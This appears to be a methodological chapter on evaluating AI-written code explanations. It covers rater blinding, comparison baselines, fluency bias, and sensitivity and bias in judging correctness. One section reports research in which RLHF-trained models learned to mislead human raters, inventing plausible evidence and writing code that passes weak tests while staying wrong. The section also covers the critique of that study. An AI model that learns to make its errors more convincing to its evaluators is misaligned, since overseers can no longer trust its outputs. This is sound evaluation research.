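Usage logs record what people open, how long they look at it and what they ask next. Unlike surveys, they include users who never give an opinion. Qiao and colleagues found that only six of the 31 studies they reviewed collected such data, and they recommend combining it with ratings and performance measures.

Frequent use of a feature does not prove its quality. In Nam and colleagues' explainer, participants most often used a button that summarised the selected code, but only 53% considered it very or extremely important, compared with 97% for typing their own questions. The summary took one click, and some of the other buttons worked only after users had opened it. In the e-book study, students opened line-by-line explanations most often but rated them lowest, although the difference in ratings was not significant.

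How often people use a tool also depends on how much they need it. Students using CodeAid, who had assignments to hand in, asked for help with bugs four times as often as they asked for explanations, even though the help was less accurate and they liked it less. A long series of questions can even be a sign of failure, because users ask again when the first answer doesn't help. Download counts are even less informative, since they include people who installed an extension and never opened it.

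Feedback buttons, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, let users rate a particular explanation while they still remember it. Researchers can then check that explanation against the code. A comment box also lets users give the reason for their rating. Some CodeAid users who gave an explanation few stars called it inaccurate, while others said it was too short or covered only what they already knew.

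Most users don't rate every explanation, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 explanations, of which 100 contain an error, and users notice 30 of the errors. If they press thumbs-up for a tenth of the 970 explanations that seem fine and thumbs-down for half of the 30 that don't, the result is 97 to 15, or 87% approval. If they press thumbs-down for only a fifth of the 30, approval rises to 94%, although the explanations are the same and 90% of them are correct. In both cases, about seven of the 97 thumbs-up are for explanations with an error that nobody noticed.

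## Hiding the source and choosing the comparison

People who used CodeAid or GPTutor knew that a language model had written the explanations, and that knowledge alone can raise or lower a rating. Blinding hides who or what wrote a text, but it doesn't stop raters from preferring long or tidy explanations. If a study compares a model with people, the researchers must also choose which people, and that choice can determine the result.

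### How a hidden source shows through

Removing the author's name doesn't hide the source if the texts look different. A model may use stock opening phrases, as GPT-3 did in the Auckland study, build every explanation the same way, and never misspell a word. One such text is weak evidence of its source, but a rater who reads ten learns the pattern. Participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues recognised ChatGPT's answers about 81% of the time.

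Length can also reveal the source. The three raters in the study by Chen and colleagues weren't told whether a teaching assistant or OpenAI's o1 model had written the feedback they scored. But the model's messages averaged 61 words, while seven of the nine assistants averaged fewer than 40. The raters had also discussed 60 messages in their practice rounds, half of them from the model, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn its style. Chen and colleagues didn't ask them to guess the source, so it's unclear how well the blinding worked.

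Some clues to the source are faults that raters are supposed to notice. Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback on Feedback*, studied 32 trainee teachers in Germany who had written about a poem. Half received feedback from their teacher and half from Llama 3, an openly available model given ten of the teacher's earlier comments to imitate. The only students who mentioned invented content or excessive praise as clues were those who had guessed the source correctly. Writing style was a less reliable clue and misled some students. Researchers can standardise style, but if they edit out invented content, they change the quality they want to measure.

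### Preparing the texts

Suppose a study compares the student's phrase "to find the largest value within the array" with a model's explanation that opens with "Certainly!" and has a bold heading. Researchers can hide the source as follows:

1. Give all authors the same instructions, including a word limit if length isn't under study. Shortening the texts afterwards risks removing a correct detail or creating an error.
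2. Use the same layout for every text, and delete greetings, headings and closing offers of help.
3. Have someone who won't rate the texts replace the authors' names with codes and keep the key.
4. Shuffle the texts separately for each rater, and give each rater only a few.
5. After the last rating, ask who or what wrote each text, how sure the rater is and what gave it away. Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues.

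Grammar is harder to deal with. Changing the student's phrase to "The function finds the largest value within the array" removes a clue to its source, but it also removes a difference in fluency that probably affected the Auckland ratings. Researchers should make the correction if they want to compare only the content, but not if they want to know which text students would rather receive.

### Testing the guesses against chance

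Rüdian and colleagues told their students that half of them had received automatically generated feedback, then asked them to guess whether they were in that half. Ten were uncertain. Of the other 22, 13 (59%) guessed correctly.

If all 22 had tossed a coin, the probability of exactly k correct guesses would be

C(22, k) / 2²²

where C(22, k) is the number of ways to choose k students out of 22. Adding up the probabilities for 13 to 22 correct guesses gives 26%. Coin tosses would therefore do at least this well about one time in four, so the result is no evidence that students could recognise the source. For that probability to fall below 5%, at least 16 would have had to guess correctly.

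But 13 correct guesses don't prove that the blinding worked either. If students could identify the source 70% of the time, a group of 22 would still get fewer than 16 right about half the time. The 95% range around the observed 59% runs from 39% to 77%. With 100 independent guesses, 59 correct would be just enough to suggest that raters could tell the source. Ten raters who each judge ten texts don't provide 100 independent guesses, though, because one rater may know the model's style well and get all ten right.

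An overall percentage can also mislead if raters favour one answer. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) reports that students in a writing course always recognised the source of their feedback. Students in other courses correctly identified 81% of the human feedback but only 51% of the feedback from a large language model. If "human" and "machine" were the only possible answers, these students called 49% of the model's feedback human, compared with 81% of the human feedback. Students who couldn't tell the difference would have called both human equally often, so the blinding partly failed in these courses too, even though the 51% looks like guesswork on its own.

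Wrong guesses can affect ratings as well. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites a study in which people viewed feedback more positively when they mistook it for human work than when they correctly attributed it to AI. But liking a text could also lead someone to conclude that a person wrote it. To find out which caused the other, researchers have to assign the labels themselves.

### The same text under two labels

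Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, had Claude Sonnet 4 comment on the programs of 148 adults who were learning to create pictures with code. They told two groups that the comments came from an AI and a third group that they came from a human teaching assistant. One of the AI groups received its comments after five seconds. The other two groups waited a minute, so that speed wouldn't reveal the source.

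Participants who believed their assistant was human rated the comments 4.44 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.21 in the AI group that waited equally long, but the difference was not significant. They also spent 28% more time on each part of the tutorial, but this result narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. Participants who waited for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than those who got it quickly, so a study that compares a teacher's slow replies with a model's instant ones also tests the effect of waiting.

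Of the 50 people in the "human" group, 23 didn't believe the label. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than participants who had waited for openly labelled AI feedback, and more of them skimmed the comments. Morris and Maes acknowledge that they didn't assign belief at random. The sceptics may have differed from the others in ways the initial survey missed, so the false label may not have caused their poorer work. For the same reason, excluding the sceptics may make the human label look more beneficial than it was. Comparing all 50 with the AI group would show the effect of the label on everyone who received it.

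In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) tested whether labelling a tutor as human or AI affected how 27 computer science students felt while practising explaining Python code. Each student chatted with a "human tutor" and an "AI tutor", both played by the same researcher. The median score for how competent students felt was 10 out of 12 with both tutors. Students felt more connected to the "human" (19 out of 24, compared with 16) and enjoyed that session slightly more. None of the differences remained significant after correction for the four comparisons, but with 27 students the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

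In interviews, 11 of the students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine care or connection. Some felt motivated by having a person present, while others worried more about making mistakes. The labels could also have influenced the tutor. The researcher playing both parts raised this concern after ten participants, and from then on the tutor didn't know which label the student had seen.

Vu and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether an AI label raises or lowers ratings. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that people considered the source of feedback more trustworthy, especially in its expertise, when it was labeled as AI. Abendschein and colleagues found that people rated a grader higher for competence, trustworthiness and goodwill when they thought it was human. Nazaretsky and colleagues revealed the true source after a first round of ratings, and scores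 for AI feedback then fell, most of all for genuineness. A human label seems to help most when people are rating care or sincerity. Most of this research concerns feedback on people's own work, so it doesn't show how a label would affect ratings of a code explanation's accuracy.

### When raters should know the source

Blinding suits a comparison of the texts themselves. Experts who check explanations for correctness should always be blinded if possible, because who wrote a statement about the code does not affect whether it is true. But if the question is how students will respond to a tool that openly uses AI, a blinded study leaves out their reaction to knowing that AI wrote the explanations.

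The German students' answers suggest how much hiding the source can matter. Seven of the 16 who received the model's feedback described it as motivating, the same number as in the teacher's group. Rüdian and colleagues then asked all 32 to assume that their feedback was automatically generated. Twenty said this would make it less valuable, 14 missed the teacher's interest or appreciation, and nobody named an emotional or social benefit. Asking students how the information "changes" their view invites them to report a change, and half of them had actually received the teacher's feedback. Even so, the blinded answers alone would not have revealed this resistance.

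If users will know the source, the study should include a labelled condition. Researchers can tell a random half of the raters the true source of each explanation and hide it from the rest. The blinded ratings show how the texts compare, and the difference between the two groups' ratings shows the effect of the label. True labels also avoid the disbelief that Morris and Maes encountered.

The label should match what users will see in practice. Van Mullem and colleagues now use a tool in which a model drafts answers to students' questions and a teacher edits them before sending. Labeling those answers "AI" in a study would misdescribe them and could affect their ratings. *AI, Expert or Peer?* cites a study in which feedback produced jointly by people and AI received the highest ratings.

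### What a blind ranking leaves out

Even a perfectly blinded ranking measures only relative quality. In a study by Balse and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 and five undergraduate assistants explained the errors in 30 student solutions to six Python problems. Rankers who didn't know which explanations came from the model gave GPT-3.5 a mean rank of 2.48, almost matching the best assistant's 2.45. If every ranking covered all six explanations, the other four assistants averaged about 4.0.

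Two experienced instructors also checked the model's 30 explanations and found that 28 identified at least one real error in the program, but 15 contained a false statement and 10 missed an error. Only 10 had neither fault, so five must have had both. Explanations from one source can therefore rank near the top even when two thirds of them are flawed.

The instructors would need to check the assistants' explanations in the same way to find out whether they were any better. If most were also wrong, the model's explanations had only been compared with weak ones, but if most were correct, the rankers had overlooked errors or valued something else more highly.

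A mean rank, like a mean rating, can hide a split between high and low placements, so researchers should also publish how often each author came first, second and so on. Rankers who wrote some of the texts should skip their own, because blinding can't hide the source of those texts from them.

### Which text the model has to beat

A sensible comparison is the text that readers would get if there were no model. In a large course, that might be an answer from whichever assistant is free. Chen and colleagues asked nine assistants to write feedback without a time limit, and each covered a third of the 90 student answers. The model averaged 8.50 out of 10. The assistants ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with an average of 7.91, and only two scored higher than the model. If the researchers had recruited only one assistant, they could have found the model clearly better or clearly worse, depending on which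 one they chose.

The best assistant was also a co-instructor of the course. Chen and colleagues argue for comparing models with average assistants rather than exceptional ones, because most students deal with average ones. They also suspect that models have won some earlier comparisons partly because the human feedback was much shorter. In their own data, authors who wrote more tended to score higher, but with only ten authors the correlation could be due to chance. The assistant with the longest messages averaged 83 words and scored 7.80, while another averaged 22 words and scored 8.23.

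Human answers are easier to beat when they were written under time pressure. Van Mullem and colleagues compared models' answers with those that educators had given during a programming course. In the published example, a student asked a question at 23:38 and got a reply three minutes later. The answers from these educators, whom the researchers call the "best available human", averaged 2.925 out of 5, while Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 3.335.

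The two averages don't cover the same questions. The model answered all 170, but only 134 had an educator's answer, mostly because the students had solved the other problems themselves or no longer needed help. This can't plausibly explain the gap. For the model to have averaged only 2.925 on the 134 shared questions, it would have needed an average of

(170 × 3.335 − 134 × 2.925) / 36 = 4.86

on the remaining 36, close to a perfect score.

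The scoring method is a more serious concern. A judge model compared each answer with one that a single expert had written for the study. Van Mullem and colleagues had also tried many versions of the prompt on these questions and used the same judge to pick the best one. The educators had no such preparation, and they were trying to help a student rather than cover everything the expert would later mention. The judge may also favour text written by models. When Chen and colleagues used o1 as a judge, it scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did, and the assistants' feedback lower.

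The result therefore supports using a model to draft answers when the alternative is a quick reply, but it doesn't show that models explain better than people. An expert with time would be much harder to beat. No model could outscore the expert on this scale, because the expert's own answers would score 5 by definition.

Measurements by Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the result also depends on whether a model is compared with students or experts. They collected line-by-line explanations of four Java programs from 60 students, two experts and ChatGPT, which they ran with three prompts. They used automatic measures rather than human ratings. These included the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling needed to read a text, and METEOR, a word-overlap score.

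| Author | Tokens for all 33 lines (median) | Gunning fog index | Overlap with the experts (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 690 | 8.5 | – |
| ChatGPT | 625 | 9.0 | 0.27 |
| Students | 250 | 8.0 | 0.14 |

ChatGPT wrote two and a half times as much as the students but slightly less than the experts. Raters who like detail, as the Auckland students did, might therefore prefer ChatGPT's explanations to the students' but not to the experts', even if every line was correct. ChatGPT's explanations had about 520 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) with the simplest prompt and about 770 with the most elaborate, so the researchers' choice of prompt determined whether they were shorter or longer than the experts'.

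Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's explanations were closer to the experts' than the students' were on every similarity measure. Their figures support this for three of the four measures, but on chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, the students scored slightly higher (0.33, against 0.32 for ChatGPT).

Classmates may be a weak comparison for another reason. Qiao and colleagues attribute students' preference for model-written explanations to students often lacking the skills to write better ones. One of the 60 students explained the line `private int y` as "Creates a new object class called Point", when it only declares a variable that holds a whole number. Comparing a model with classmates is useful if a course would otherwise have students explain code to each other, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could replace a teacher's explanations.

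If readers would otherwise get no explanation, a study should compare the model's explanation with none, but ratings are a poor way to do so. People tend to rate getting help above getting none, even if the help does little for them. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Meyer and colleagues with 459 secondary school students who were revising English essays. Students who received feedback from GPT-3.5 rated it 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the control group rated a general instruction to revise, but their revised essays were only 0.19 standard deviations better.

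## When raters accept explanations that read well but are wrong

The blind ranking by Balse and colleagues did not show whether the rankers had noticed the false statements in half of GPT-3.5's explanations. To find out, researchers have to ask raters whether each explanation is correct and compare their answers with the truth.

### Twelve programmers and eight questions

Kabir and colleagues did this with some of the ChatGPT answers they had already labelled. They recruited 12 programmers by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. The programmers had three to eight years' experience. The researchers drew eight of the labelled questions at random, of which ChatGPT had answered five incorrectly and three correctly.

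For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer from Stack Overflow, in random order and in the same format. They rated both answers from 1 to 5, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and could skip unfamiliar topics. Together they rated 56 pairs, which works out at just over four minutes per pair to read a question and two answers, check them and fill in about a dozen survey items.

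| Average rating | Human answers | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Useful | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Concise | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensive | 3.89 | 3.98 |

Overall, the programmers sensibly favored the human answers, preferring them in 65% of pairs and rating them significantly higher on everything except comprehensiveness. But when judging individual answers, they failed to recognize 39% of the wrong ones. They rated only about 35 wrong answers, so the margin of error on that 39% is at least 16 percentage points.

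ChatGPT's average of 3.21 for correctness combines right and wrong answers. If participants rated its right answers as highly as the human ones and saw all eight questions equally often, its wrong answers would have averaged about 2.5, which suggests that participants doubted them but didn't firmly reject them.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of pairs, close to the 37.5% of questions it had answered correctly, but nothing suggests that they were more likely to choose it when it was right. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with 62.5% of all the ChatGPT answers in the study. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the higher share could be due to chance.

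Participants usually recognised ChatGPT's answers, so mistaking the chatbot for a person explains at most part of this. In the interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 said that its logical, thorough and readable explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Four liked its polite, well-structured language, and one said "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Ten named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so they weren't knowingly choosing style over it.

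Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between participants' expertise in a topic and whether they missed errors. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because participants rated their own familiarity, could skip the topics they knew least about, and saw so few wrong answers that the study could only have detected a strong link. All 12 participants tested code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors that required running something or reading long documentation to find.

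### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Participants who said that readable explanations had misled them were describing an effect that psychologists have studied with much simpler texts. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in easily read black on white and others in hard-to-read yellow on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at chance level. The colour of the text was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so readers must have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth.

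Wording can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed sayings to be more accurate than unrhymed ones. The Auckland students similarly rated a complete sentence as more accurate than a nearly identical fragment.

People can also learn to treat difficulty in reading as a sign of truth. According to Antes and colleagues, Unkelbach first repeated the result with high- and low-contrast text, then trained participants on statements that were true when they were hard to read. Afterwards, participants tended to judge hard-to-read statements true. This suggests that readers trust smooth text because, in their experience, it has usually come from somebody who took care. But a language model writes equally smoothly whether a statement is true or false.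 A rater who has often caught a model's mistakes in well-written text may learn to trust smooth writing less, but one who never discovers the mistakes has no reason to.

Making explanations harder to read is a doubtful remedy. Antes and colleagues cite research by Alter in which awkward fonts led people to reconsider their first answers, but later studies suggest the effect may be unreliable. Changing the questionnaire looks more promising. In a study by Street and Kingstone, people's tendency to believe statements appeared only when they could not answer "unsure". A rater who must choose between "correct" and "incorrect" may therefore choose "correct" because they see no reason to object, which is another argument for an "I can't tell" option.

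None of these experiments used code, and a one-line statement gives readers little to examine besides its appearance. A code explanation comes with the code, so raters have something to check it against. Ease of reading probably matters most when they can't or don't check.

### Longer and more confident explanations

Kabir and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's answers differed from human answers in tone. Across 2,000 pairs of answers, words such as "because" were 24% more frequent in ChatGPT's, and tentative words such as "perhaps" were 10% less frequent. People more often warned of side effects in their answers. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone can mislead raters.

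Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied how certain explanations sounded and how long they were. The 179 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty.

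Participants were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. For long versus short explanations, the data were 25 times as likely if the longer ones raised confidence as if length made no difference. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence compared with no explanation was even stronger.

To test whether the extra words helped participants judge the answers, Steyvers and colleagues compared the confidence ratings for correct and incorrect answers. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which works like the common-language effect size from the Auckland study. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any reasons. The extra words, about a hundred of them, raised participants' confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from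 wrong ones.

The models' internal probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much better than participants' ratings did. In an earlier experiment with ordinary explanations, the ratings had an AUC of about 0.6, while the models' probabilities for the same answers reached about 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, participants' judgments improved. Confident wording is therefore misleading only if it appears regardless of how likely the answer is to be correct.

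Length may have less effect on ratings of code explanations than on ratings of answers to exam questions, because longer explanations can contain more statements that raters can check against particular lines of code. But a rater who doesn't check them is in the same position as these participants, most of whom lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves.

### What checking costs

Many people don't check an answer even when checking takes only a click. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

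When no links were shown, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong. Explanations also made participants more confident, and fewer of them wanted to ask a follow-up question. Links without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%.

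Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When participants opened one, they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question and were right 60% of the time, compared with 1.1 minutes and 49% when they didn't. Participants chose when to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more often. When Theta was wrong, even participants who had opened a source gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

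A careful reader could have caught some of the errors without checking another source, because the explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Such contradictions lowered agreement with wrong answers only from 83% to 70%.

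The flawed explanation of `LargestValue` contains the same kind of contradiction, between its stated purpose and the word "smaller", so a rater could notice the mistake without reading any C. If the explanation had said throughout that the function finds the smallest value, it would have been consistent, and a rater could have found the mistake only by checking the code. Researchers who plant mistakes in explanations (seeded errors) should record whether each mistake contradicts the rest of the explanation or only the code, because contradictions within the text are easier to find.

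To check an explanation against code, a rater usually has to find the relevant line, understand it and perhaps run it on an example. Reading a confident paragraph takes seconds, so a rater who is paid per text or has a lab session to finish has good reason to skip the check.

### Training a model on what raters approve

Developers train language models on human ratings, so raters' mistakes can affect future explanations as well as a study's results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the original model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters give high ratings to explanations that are convincing but wrong, this process may teach the model to make its errors more convincing.

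Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, without being told which outputs came from before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The readers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

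For the stories, the researchers based the training signal on either general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, or ratings of arguments about the stories. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial run.

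| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

Raters approved more outputs after the training, but correctness barely changed. For the stories with general preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters were judging wrong answers to the same questions.

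The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after the model was trained and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the programmers relied on tests instead of following the logic. Incorrect programs from the trained model passed all three to five of a programmer's tests, whereas those written before training had typically failed the first. On the story questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often.

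In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens during training, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The model that supplied the rewards was never given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

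Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the stories with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and a request to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or retrain the model on the other two signals.

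Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that they had withheld the story on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. But their paper had presented the training as standard practice without mentioning the shortened inputs or the missing story, so the critics have the better case on that point. The result shows what can happen under this kind of training, but it doesn't show what RLHF usually does.

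The programming result is harder to dismiss. The program also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

The finding about the raters still holds despite the criticism: they accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after training, regardless of how it learned to write its arguments. The flaw in the training also resembles a common situation in studies of code explanations. A reward model without the story can score an argument only on how it sounds, and a student who can't read the code has to judge an explanation the same way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still cites the experiment as its closest prior result and describes checking as "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip".

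### Sensitivity and bias

A rater who accepts many wrong explanations may be unable to tell them from correct ones, or may accept nearly everything. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart "sensitivity" and a general tendency to say yes or no "bias". To measure both, a study needs to include explanations of correct and incorrect answers and calculate a separate acceptance rate for each.

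*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment that used problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry rather than code. High school graduates each saw eight problems from the Indian entrance exam JEE Advanced. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but familiar enough for them to follow an explanation. The model DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

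Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either an explanation arguing for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace.

Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because half the answers were right, we can also calculate the share of wrong answers accepted. For the explanation in favour, recall was 75% and precision 56.2%. At those rates, given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, participants would accept 75 right answers and about 133 answers in total (75 / 0.562), so about 58 of the wrong answers.

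| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (sensitivity) | Average (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 57% |
| Explanation in favour | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 67% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 57% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 66% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 58% |

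The paper also gives the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by less than 1.5 points.

The gap is a simple measure of sensitivity. A rater who tossed a coin or accepted every answer would have a gap of zero. The average of the two rates shows the bias, and 50% is neutral here because half the answers were right. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such data, measures sensitivity with d′ (d-prime), which converts both rates to positions on a normal curve before subtracting. For the first three rows, d′ is 0.19, 0.46 and 0.54, which puts them in the same order as the gap does.

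Adding arguments for and against left the average acceptance rate at 57% but widened the gap between right and wrong answers from 8 to 21 points, as participants accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The explanation in favour widened the gap from 8 to 17 points and raised the average by about ten points. It made participants somewhat better at judging answers, but also more likely to accept them.

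### Persuasive, but perhaps informative too

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about five. If it had persuaded people regardless of correctness, both should have risen by a similar amount. The reasoning trace produced the same gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as the two-sided arguments did, and the same overall accuracy of 60.4%. These two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers, whether right or wrong.

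The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47% in the group that saw no explanation, 44% with the explanation in favour, and 41% with arguments for and against. By that definition, every kind of explanation reduced false trust, although the paper describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as increasing it.

False trust also depends on how many of the AI's answers are wrong. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With the explanation in favour, they would accept 675 of 900 right answers and 58 of 100 wrong ones. False trust would fall from 44% to 8%, even though their judgment would be no better and they would still accept more than half of the wrong answers. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers don't depend on how often the AI is wrong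 in this way, so they are easier to compare between studies.

The samples are too small for firm conclusions either way. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two gaps has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, and the largest difference in the table is 13. The true margin is probably wider, because each participant contributed eight judgments. The increase in average acceptance with a one-sided explanation is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

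The conclusion best fits participants who said they couldn't solve the problem. Their accuracy was 47% without an explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, and 57% with arguments on both sides. These subgroups are even smaller, but students who need an explanation because they can't read the code would be in much the same position as these participants.

Helpfulness ratings did not reliably show which version helped people judge answers correctly. Participants found the explanation in favour helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other version, and the reasoning trace in 57%, but their accuracy was slightly higher with the trace. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they called it unhelpful. The question was whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its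 answer, so a "yes" may mean little more than that the answer had convinced them.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. Those given ordinary explanations were about as accurate as those using a search engine, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing workers arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the search engine did, so two-sided explanations are not clearly a substitute for looking at the evidence.

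### Measuring both in a study of code explanations

The 12 programmers missed 39% of the wrong answers, but that figure doesn't show whether they struggled to tell wrong answers from correct ones or were biased towards accepting answers. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often the programmers rejected ChatGPT's three correct answers. If they rejected hardly any, they could tell the difference reasonably well but tended to accept answers when unsure. If they rejected 60%, their verdicts were worthless, because they rejected wrong answers at almost the same rate (61%).

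If a study put an error in every explanation, raters who distrust all AI would seem excellent at finding errors. Raters who expect an error because the instructions mention one would do almost as well. Researchers should therefore include correct explanations and avoid telling raters how many are flawed.

The best comparison uses two versions of the same explanation. For `LargestValue`, half the raters could see the flawed version and the other half the same text with "smaller" changed to "greater". Both versions have the same length, tone and structure, so none of these can explain a difference in acceptance. If 80% of raters accept the correct version and 75% accept the flawed one, the error has made almost no difference, and high ratings from these raters are weak evidence that an explanation is true.

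## Checking ratings against what people can do

A rater who correctly accepts an explanation may still be unable to use it. Performance measures test what readers can do after reading an explanation, such as predicting a function's output or repairing a program, regardless of what they think of it.

### Five measures in order of effort

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments that measured how well people understood code. In 33, participants answered questions about the code, and in 26 they worked out its output. Only seven involved finding a bug, and only three involved fixing one. Researchers can use the same tasks to test an explanation.

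| Measure | Task for `LargestValue` | What success suggests about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting output | "What does the function return for 3, 8 and 5?" | It conveys what the code does in a given case |
| Answering questions | "Why does the loop start at position 1?" | It conveys how or why the code works |
| Fixing a bug | Repair a copy that returns the smallest value | It helps readers find and change the right line |
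| Transfer to new code | Without the explanation, write a function that returns the position of the largest value | It taught something that applies elsewhere |
| Delayed test | Do a similar task a week later | What it taught has lasted |

Readers can predict a function's output in less than a minute, and a computer can mark their answers. But the test needs an input for which readers who understood the code and readers misled by the explanation would give different answers. For example, suppose the function returns 8 for the inputs 3, 8 and 5, but a flawed explanation leads readers to predict 3. Testing them on 7, 7 and 7 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both groups would give the same answer. The function also needs a neutral name, such as `foo`, so that readers can't guess what it does from the name.

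Questions can test whether readers understand why the code produces a result, as well as what the result is. Readers can often answer by repeating a phrase from the explanation, so the best questions are about something the explanation implies but doesn't state.

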